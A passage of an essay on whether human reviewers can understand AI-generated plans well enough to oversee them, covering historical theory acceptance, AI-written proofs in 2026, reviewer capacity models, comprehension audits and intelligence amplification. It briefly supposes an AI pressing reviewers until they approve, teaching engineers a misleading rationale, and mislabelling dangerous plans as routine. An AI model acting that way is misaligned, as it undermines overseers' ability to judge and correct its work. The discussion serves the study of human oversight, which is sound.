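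New measurements reopened the question in the 1950s. Many rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, and old rocks from different continents gave directions that were hard to reconcile unless the continents had moved. Surveys at sea also found stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism on the ocean floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, suggested that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and moves away on both sides. Because the Earth's field reverses from time to time, the floor should carry matching stripes on either side of a ridge, at distances given by

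distance from the ridge = speed of spreading × time since the reversal

By current dating, Earth's magnetic field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, and an earlier reversal happened about 990,000 years ago. If the sea floor moves 4.5 centimetres a year, the stripe edges left by these reversals should be about 35 and 45 kilometres from the ridge. The dates came from lava on land, so nobody could adjust them to suit the sea floor, and a single speed had to fit a whole series of stripes.

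In 1966 researchers at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York published a ship's magnetic record across a ridge in the South Pacific. The magnetic stripes on the two sides were almost mirror images and closely fitted the dated reversals of Earth's magnetic field. Many scientists at Lamont had opposed continental drift but changed their minds because of these data.

A second prediction concerned the faults that connect offset sections of a ridge. Most geologists would have inferred from the map that the two sides of such a fault had slid in the direction that pulled the sections apart. John Tuzo Wilson, who had once rejected drift, argued in 1965 that they should be sliding the opposite way. In 1967, Lynn Sykes used earthquake records to show that Wilson was right.

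By 1968 geophysicists had also turned the idea into a tool. They treated the Earth's surface as a few rigid plates, each rotating about a fixed point, or pole. The speed at which one plate moves past another is then

v = ωR sin θ

where ω is the rate of rotation, R is the Earth's radius and θ is the angle between the pole and the place in question. For a rotation of one degree per million years, the speed is about 11 centimetres a year at 90 degrees from the pole and half that at 30 degrees. Researchers anywhere could use this to predict what they should find at a plate boundary. Wegener's basic idea had waited more than 50 years, but most specialists changed their minds within about five years of the 1963 proposal.

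### General relativity

Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915. It immediately explained a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. It also predicted that the Sun would bend light passing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's theory gave. During the eclipse of May 1919, British expeditions measured 1.98 arcseconds in Brazil and 1.61 on the island of Príncipe. A second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure, but the astronomers discounted it because its images were out of focus. An American team's measurement at the 1922 eclipse, 1.72 arcseconds, removed much of the remaining doubt.

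The successful prediction made Einstein famous, but it may have mattered no more to physicists than the older fact about Mercury. The historian Stephen Brush examined their technical writing in 1989 and found that they gave the bending of light no extra weight for having been predicted. If he is right, experts can be persuaded by an explanation of something they already knew, provided they can see that nobody adjusted the theory to fit it.

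However, very few physicists learned to work with general relativity between the mid-1920s and the mid-1950s, because Newton's theory was accurate enough for almost everything they could measure. Interest revived when Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured gravity's effect on light in a laboratory in 1960 and astronomers identified quasars, extremely bright and distant objects, in 1963. The textbook *Gravitation*, by Charles Misner, Kip Thorne and John Wheeler, followed in 1973. Physicists had therefore accepted the theory for about 40 years before many of them could use it. Geologists learned plate tectonics faster, probably because it explained things they were already working on, such as earthquakes and mountain ranges.

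### Proofs that people could not check

The gap between accepting a result and understanding it is even wider in mathematics, because a proof can be too long for anyone to check. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer calculation to show that none of these could occur in such a map.

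Some mathematicians objected that they couldn't check the calculations by hand and that the proof gave little idea of why four colours are enough. Checking by hand had not been very reliable either. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it 11 years later. In 2005, Georges Gonthier verified a simplified version of the computer proof using software that checks every logical step. Mathematicians accept the theorem, but nobody has published a proof short enough to check without a computer.

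Thomas Hales had a similar experience with the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramids grocers use to stack oranges. He announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and a large amount of computer code and data. Twelve referees worked on it for years before reporting that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. Hales meanwhile led a project to verify the whole proof by computer, which settled whether it was correct when it finished in 2014.

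Without such a check, mathematicians still disagree about Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. Mochizuki, a respected mathematician in Kyoto, posted the proof in 2012. It ran to some 500 pages and relied on a theory he had developed largely alone, so few others could follow it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in March 2018 and concluded that a specific essential step did not work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. He was chief editor of the journal that published the proof in 2021, but he took no part in the decision. Most number theorists have not accepted the proof.

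An AI or its developers could make the same reply to any reviewer who refused a plan. If each refusal leads to more lessons and only approval ends them, the reviewers will eventually approve or give up. Before the lessons start, the operator should decide what would show that an engineer has understood Q, and then accept a refusal from anyone who meets that standard. Reviewers could also name the step they reject, as Scholze and Stix did, so that other specialists can examine it.

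### The AI-written mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems it reported on and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks each logical step.

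A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others.

People have examined only part of the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were notable, and only one had a formal Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes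 him and also describes a mathematician who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

A Lean proof makes logical errors very unlikely, but someone still has to check that the statement it proves is the one people care about. For example, an AI's valid proof that the grid survives every fault on a list is worthless if the list is empty. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

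The written explanation may not match the formal proof either. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found different arguments in the Lean proof and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. But a mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the result holds would have been studying a different argument from the one Lean verified. An AI could mislead engineers in the same way if it taught them a reason its calculation didn't rely on, even if it said nothing false about the plan's safety.

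Two later results show that people can be certain of a result without fully understanding it. The first concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the theory mathematically sound, and that five physicists would assess the proof. On 10 November they accepted the result after checking that the formal statement, in about a million lines of Lean, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the 1,147-page written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes what they accepted, pointing out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties of the theory, which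 OpenAI had not established. Proof-checking software can't resolve this, because the dispute is about which theorem was worth proving.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library ran it through several independent checkers. The groups certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Formal verification had taken 29 years for the four-colour theorem and 16 for the Kepler conjecture.

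Understanding has not kept pace. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in his own proof and researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations short enough to follow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but awards it only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

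Mathematicians can build on a theorem once they know it is true, and knowing why it is true also lets them adapt the argument to other problems and see where it would stop working. Dongryul Kim, a researcher in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his own work. In a Financial Times interview summarized in Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), he said he still didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the ideas in the October manuscripts to lead to many kinds of new work if and when the relevant mathematicians understand them, but he adds that people could instead leave the understanding to AI as well.

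### What a review panel would lack

Geologists who opposed continental drift, including some at Lamont, could test Vine's and Wilson's predictions without first accepting the theory, because they already trusted instruments such as the magnetometer. Engineers can likewise ask for predictions based on Q about new cases, which they can check with instruments they already trust. They could also give the method for calculating Q to other grid operators, who might find uses for it or discover where it fails.

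The geologists had other advantages that a panel of engineers may not have. Groups in Britain, Canada and the United States competed with each other, ships could survey one ridge after another, and nobody had to reach a conclusion by a certain date. The engineers may have only one AI, one winter to plan for and a deployment deadline.

History is also a biased guide to how open-minded reviewers should be. People remember Wegener because he turned out to be largely right, and have forgotten most of the ideas that geologists rightly rejected. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* notes that conservatism among scientific reviewers can keep errors out. An operator therefore can't use the cases above to estimate how often a panel that accepted new ideas quickly would be wrong.

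Even a community of experts can lose some independence if the party making a claim chooses who examines it. On 25 October an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted advised AI companies not to choose in advance who would receive their results and present them to others. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* lists the panel's reasons, including unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result the next day, with its five physicists already chosen. The same concerns would apply if an AI company picked the reviewers for its system's plan for the grid.

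Formal proof is the part of this history that has become much faster, and it could help with some plans. An AI might prove that its plan keeps Q above 0.62 after every fault in a mathematical model of the grid, and software could check the proof in a day. The engineers would still have to find out whether the model behaves like the real grid in January and whether a grid with Q above 0.62 survives.

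## Whether human learning can keep up with deployment

Software can check a long formal proof in a day, but engineers may need weeks to learn the ideas behind it. An operator with one winter plan to approve may be able to wait while they learn. If its AI system proposes new plans every week, the operator has to know how many of them its reviewers have time to understand well enough to judge.

### How many plans a panel can handle

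A simple model gives a rough answer:

plans per month = (reviewers × learning hours each) / (learners per plan × hours per concept × new concepts per plan)

Suppose the operator has ten reviewers who can each spend 100 hours a month on lessons. It wants two people to learn the concepts behind each plan, a concept takes 40 hours to learn, and each plan depends on three new ones. The panel can then handle

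(10 × 100) / (2 × 40 × 3) = 1,000 / 240 ≈ 4.2

or about four plans a month. If the reviewers already know two thirds of the concepts from earlier plans, each plan brings only one new concept and the figure rises to about twelve.

That increase depends on sending each plan to people who have learned its concepts. If only two engineers know Q and both are busy, someone else has to learn it from the beginning. The operator could let pairs of reviewers specialize, but then only two people could judge any plan that uses Q, and they might share a misunderstanding.

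The model also leaves out the time for testing and voting. If these take each reviewer ten hours per plan, the panel can still handle nearly four plans a month when each contains three new concepts, but only ten when each contains one. Even if no plan contained a new concept, the panel could not handle more than 50 a month. Reviewers also need time to revise what they have learned. A reviewer who knows 30 concepts and spends an hour a month revising each one has only 70 hours left for new ones.

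Hiring more reviewers increases the number of plans that can be judged but doesn't make judging any one plan faster, because each reviewer still needs 120 hours, or about five weeks at this pace, to learn three concepts. Reviewers could divide the concepts among themselves, but then nobody would understand the whole plan.

### How fast AI work is growing

Nobody publishes a count of AI plans that depend on unfamiliar concepts. The available figures mostly describe software, where AI companies do much of their own work.

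Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, up from every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, a newer model could do tasks that take a person 12 hours. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 3.5 months, using data from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, but notes that the tasks cover only coding.

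If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. The number of plans may not grow at the same rate, but if it did, it would rise from four a month to 32 after a year. An operator that relied on hiring would then need 80 reviewers after one year and 640 after two. For the original ten reviewers to keep up after one year, the average number of new concepts per plan would have to fall from three to about 0.4.

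The volume of code has also grown quickly. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google also say AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

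Other estimates are lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tools made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Globaia reports that METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

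Anthropic says that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they are merged. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

A formula that METR (2026) uses to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers shows why one slow step matters so much:

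speedup = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster they now code, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for their other work. Suppose coding took half their time (β = 0.5) and extra code can't substitute for any of their other work (σ = 0). Coding ten times faster would then make them only 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8, times as fast overall, and no improvement in coding could make them more than twice as fast. Lessons that AI can't shorten would limit a planning project in the same way.

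### How much understanding is enough

How long reviewers take to learn a concept depends on how well they have to know it. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) call the minimum level of understanding the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can find errors that a fluent answer hides, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and ask for help. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for failing at another.

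An engineer would have to notice an implausible value of Q, work out which assumption had failed when a power station went offline, and refuse to use the plan in conditions it was not meant for. She would not have to calculate Q by hand. Lin and colleagues want people to keep the understanding they need for oversight, but not every skill that automation replaces.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to fail suddenly. While conditions are normal, the AI makes up for whatever its overseers no longer understand, so nobody notices the loss until an emergency. A more reliable AI can make this worse by giving people less practice at finding mistakes. They therefore recommend regularly testing overseers without AI help, for example by planting a bug in a program or an error in a patient's chart.

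This argument is plausible, but it includes no measured threshold for any job and no evidence that the decline is usually sudden. Whether the decline is gradual or sudden matters to an operator that wants to cut lessons from 40 hours to 30. With a gradual decline, its engineers will judge plans slightly worse, but if they need all 40 hours to reach the threshold, the shorter course could leave them unable to judge the plan at all.

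### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a threshold into a procedure with consequences, called a comprehension audit. The audits examine contributions, which are pieces of research or development that change a company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. Whoever directed the work has to answer for all of it, even if hundreds of AI agents carried it out.

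Auditors choose some contributions because they are important, are new or show signs of careless review, and choose others at random. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 random audits.

The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work. For each important aspect, at least one person has to understand it to the required depth:

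| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

In an invented example, a team has built a system that tests versions of a model and passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the system excludes any test run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every change and all the usual indicators looked normal.

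In another example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because they can explain the analysis and recognize the flaw when questioned. That makes sense for an audit of understanding, but a panel approving a grid plan would also need to know whether the analysis was right.

After a failure, the team stops developing that contribution, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, even for internal use. Work resumes when the team has filled the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. If a department fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals to be punished, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

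No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 of them would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. That is about 52 hours per audit, compared with 240 hours of lessons per plan in the capacity model. Audits take less time because they test knowledge that staff should already have, but staff still need time to learn it.

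Auditing a random sample works well for detecting a general loss of understanding, but it can easily miss a single disastrous plan. A company that audits 17 of its 1,000 contributions at random will miss any particular one 98% of the time. The grid operator should therefore test its reviewers on every plan that could black out the region.

### More code and fewer comments

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that people are already paying less attention by studying 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, and at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use.

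For ordinary changes with no detected AI use, a person other than the author still reviewed about 80%, the same share as before. The rate for changes with AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when larger teams are weighted more heavily. Among 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, however, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%. In projects active throughout the study, that share fell less, to a median of 40%.

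By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Multiplying these shares by the growth in code suggests that a typical contributor's work attracts as many comments as before, or slightly more. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different sets of code, but it is consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more work.

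Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved or that automated reviewers had already caught the obvious mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive, but it doesn't show how much reviewers understood in either period.

### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose the AI proposes 20 plans a month and the operator's managers expect a decision on all of them. The ten reviewers still have only 1,000 hours in total, so the time for each concept falls from 40 hours to about eight, without anyone deciding to abandon the lessons. Two people still sign every plan, and the records look the same as when the panel handled four a month.

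Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who are constantly asked for approval stop reading the requests closely, and people who rarely do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem, in which automation takes over the routine cases and leaves people with the rare, difficult ones, for which they have had the least practice.

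Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count each approval as a success when they train the next version, careless approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make reviewers even more careless. To detect this, an operator could plant known errors in some plans, or check whether reviewers spend less time on each plan while approving just as many.

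Much of their evidence comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other kinds of automation, and they present the loop as a risk rather than something they observed. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Settling this would take a study that followed the same reviewers for several years.

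Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

Competition adds to the pressure to skip the lessons, especially as AI gets faster. Suppose two companies sell plans for power grids, and each plan takes 12 weeks to prepare and three weeks to teach. A company that skips the lessons delivers 20% sooner. If AI cuts the preparation to one week, that company delivers 75% sooner, in one week instead of four.

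Bodkin and colleagues accept that AI companies might weaken comprehension audits to stay ahead of rivals. They add that companies also have reasons to invest in understanding, since losing track of their own systems is bad for them. Still, they think the strongest protection would be outside rules that bind every competitor. Time pressure can also exist without competition, since a regional grid operator may have no rival but still has to act before the first frost.

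### Why the numbers might work out

Most plans may not need lessons. If the AI proposes 200 plans a month but only 2% are both consequential and based on new concepts, the panel has to learn about only four, which it can manage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent act without approval within set limits, so that people save their attention for decisions that need it.

Someone then has to sort the plans very accurately. If 1% of the 196 plans that skip the lessons are consequential, about two a month get through without proper review, half as many as the panel examines. The AI should not do the sorting alone, since it could miss the danger that a reviewer would need to find and label the plan routine.

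Many plans may also share the same concepts. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Reading 800 fixes is a lot of work, but they probably didn't involve 800 new ideas. If grid plans are similar, an engineer who learns Q this winter could use it to judge dozens of later plans. However, a new version of the AI might replace Q with a better measure, which the engineers would then have to learn.

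AI could also shorten the lessons. The Navy's Digital Tutor trained recruits in 16 weeks to outperform many experienced technicians. But AI help can weaken learning when it does the learner's thinking. If better teaching halves the time per concept to 20 hours and each plan introduces only one new concept, the panel can handle 25 plans a month instead of four.

### Making everyone wait

A company loses less by teaching its reviewers if its competitors have to do the same. Drug approval works this way in the United States, where a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration judges it safe and effective. The agency aims to finish a standard review in about ten months and an urgent one in six. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that help it employ more reviewers, which is one way to increase capacity without lowering the standard. But patients who need a good drug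 have to wait for the review, and a regulator can come to depend on fees from the companies it judges.

With licensing, the delay for training comes before a person starts the job instead of before each decision. Operators of American nuclear reactors must pass a written examination and a practical test, then keep training and taking tests to keep their licences. Bodkin and colleagues cite nuclear operators and pilots as precedents, but point out that such schemes test knowledge of machines whose principles people understand well. Reactors also change slowly, whereas a licence to review AI plans could go out of date with the next version of the AI.

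In 2026 some people in the AI industry began to argue for slowing AI development. Scientific American reported in June that Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI work, so that society and safety research could keep up. Bodkin and colleagues describe two later proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested checkpoints based on what models can do. Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, and requiring a delay before they use a new model for AI research.

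A three-month delay would give the ten reviewers 3,000 hours, enough for two people to learn each of 37 concepts. That assumes the developer discloses the concepts at the start and the reviewers spend the time studying. According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of these proposals makes progress depend on evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but have not promised to let them test what staff understand.

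### What decides the answer

The outcome depends on a few quantities, and people have measured hardly any of them:

| Quantity | What is known |
|---|---|
| Reviewers, their hours and learners per plan | The operator chooses these |
| Hours per concept | A small chess study gives a hint, but there is no figure for a concept like Q |
| New concepts per plan | No measurements |
| Share of plans that need lessons | No measurements |
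| Growth in AI work | Measurements of task length, and companies' own figures for code |

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts improved after spending 20 minutes or less on each. This speed is encouraging, but they were among the best players in the world and still got more than half the puzzles wrong. Engineers would need to do much better before voting on an AI's plan for a power grid.

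Even the evidence on how fast AI work is growing has gaps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

With so little evidence, the model allows almost any conclusion. Ten reviewers can handle one plan a month if a concept takes 160 hours to learn and each plan needs three new ones, but 200 a month if a concept takes five hours and only every second plan needs a new one.

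An operator could narrow this range by recording, for each of its first dozen plans, how many concepts were new to the reviewers and how many hours each reviewer needed to pass a test on held-out cases. If the twelfth plan contains as many new concepts as the first, and they take as long to teach, the reviewers will fall behind as soon as the AI starts producing plans faster.

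## Raising the reviewer's mental capacity instead of teaching

If reviewers can't learn new concepts as fast as an AI produces plans, another response is to make them better thinkers. The idea predates modern AI, and the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956. It appears in *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), a reading list that also covers drugs, education and genetic changes.

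### The argument for smarter people first

The best-known supporters of this approach today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?* on the book's website makes their case for the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that reliably pursues what people want. They think the problem is solvable, but that nobody could check a solution proposed by an AI, because today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely seems right, much as alchemists couldn't tell whether they were close to making gold.

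People made one or two steps smarter than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves and stop expecting flawed ideas to work. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because even the smartest people share most people's basic motives.

They want AI companies shut down first, and think the amplified researchers would then need years or decades, so they don't offer this as a way to keep up with those companies. They also call the approach very uncertain, and only the most promising of several options.

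Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, makes a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so more would probably help. Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't a proof. The argument also treats humanity's intelligence as a single quantity, when the danger may depend on who becomes smarter and how soon.

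His better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. For example, a surgeon has to know where to cut to help a patient, but injuring someone with a knife takes no such knowledge. If the first attempt at superhuman AI has to succeed, people can't learn what they need to know by trial and error.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

Stimulants raise alertness within hours by increasing the activity of chemical messengers such as dopamine and noradrenaline. Wessendorf (2026), in *Doping im Schachsport*, describes a 2017 trial in which 39 chess players played more than 3,000 games against a computer program set to their strength. According to the abstract of *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), the players took each of the three drugs and a placebo at different times, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which.

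The players won 3.1% to 5.9% more games on the drugs, depending on which one they took. At best, that adds about half a point in a nine-round tournament. They also thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time, which cancelled part of the gain. An engineer with a week to study a plan might benefit from thinking longer, but one deciding during an emergency might not.

Much of the benefit of stimulants may come from reducing tiredness. The review *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports that modafinil helps sleep-deprived people considerably more than rested people. Repantis (2010) pooled earlier trials and found that these drugs do less than people expect. They can also cause insomnia, high blood pressure and, rarely, psychotic symptoms.

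tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives one reason not to expect a much better pill, which it calls Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without any drawback, evolution would probably have produced it already. The law has exceptions, since a change that required more food would have put our ancestors at a disadvantage but would hardly matter now.

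Brain stimulation uses weak currents through the scalp or magnetic pulses to make brain cells more or less active. In 2025 George Zacharopoulos, Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues reported a trial in which 72 young adults practised mathematics for five days. Stimulating the front of the brain helped with learning calculations, but mainly in people with weaker connections between the front of the brain and a region further back. Reviewers also need to learn, but the trial tested arithmetic drills rather than unfamiliar concepts. Benson-Tilsen expects magnetic stimulation at most to remove obstacles to good thinking, not to improve on the best thinking a person can already do.

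### Brain implants that restore lost abilities

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and translates it into words or cursor movements. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute and rated 92% of the sentences it produced as at least mostly correct.

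This is a great improvement for someone who can barely speak, but it is well below the 160 words a minute that *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives for ordinary conversation. Typing by implant is even slower, at 22 words a minute for the faster of two participants, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

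Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 trial participants by January 2026. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the company's figures of up to 40 words a minute for typing and a target of 140 for speech. In November, Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reported that one participant had used an implant to command an AI agent. Neuralink has not published the speed or accuracy of that prototype.

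### Whether an implant could make anyone think faster

Researchers compare these devices with normal human ability in bits per second, where one bit is enough to report the result of a fair coin toss. A fast typist enters about ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because English is predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The unbearable slowness of being* that human thought and action in general typically run at about 10 bits a second. They found a range of five to 20 bits a second across nearly a century of research, according to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*.

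| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| The senses gathering data | about 1,000,000,000 |
| Speech, ignoring context | 39 |
| English conversation, allowing for context | 13 |
| Typical thought and action | about 10 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| One Neuralink participant moving a cursor | over 10 |
| Card's participant moving a cursor | 2.9 |

The two figures for speech differ because a listener can often guess the next word. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) measured how surprising each word was given the words before it, which gives the lower figure. The Neuralink participant slightly exceeded the average for able-bodied people, but some able-bodied people must exceed that average too. Even a clear lead over able-bodied people would show only that he could point quickly.

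*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute the figure of 10 bits a second. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates that body movements carry about 465 bits a second. Most of the disagreement is about what to count. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the result of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not slight differences in how hard. Writing for Paradromics in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that people stay below 50 bits a second across many mental tasks.

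Jiang also distinguishes what an implant can record from what its user means. A word may be active in someone's brain because she is about to say it, or because she has decided not to. The user has to confirm which thoughts to express, so adding electrodes helps less and less. Markus Meister expects that a person with an implant could communicate no faster than by telephone.

Faster output would hardly help a reviewer, since a yes or no is a single bit. Faster input would not help much either, because her senses already take in about 100 million times more than she can act on. The engineer in the earlier example needed only seven yes-or-no answers to find the cut-off for Q, and at 10 bits a second she could absorb them in under a second. Learning Q takes far longer because she has to work out which readings matter, connect them with what she knows, and remember the result.

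Some people hope that implants will write knowledge directly into the brain. Jiang doubts this would work for physical skills, because a pattern copied from one pianist's brain would not fit another person's hands, muscles and habits. He leaves open whether it could work for purely conceptual knowledge, which is what a reviewer of the grid plan lacks.

A more ambitious idea is to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, through electrodes. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a large gain in problem-solving would take over a million connections within one brain, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more brain cells than they record.

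### Embryo selection and gene editing

Many genetic variants each have a tiny association with intelligence test scores. Researchers add them up into a polygenic score, and Benson-Tilsen says the best scores explain over 12% of the variation in IQ. Parents using in vitro fertilization could then choose the embryo with the highest score. A standard estimate of the gain is

gain = 15 × i × r × √½

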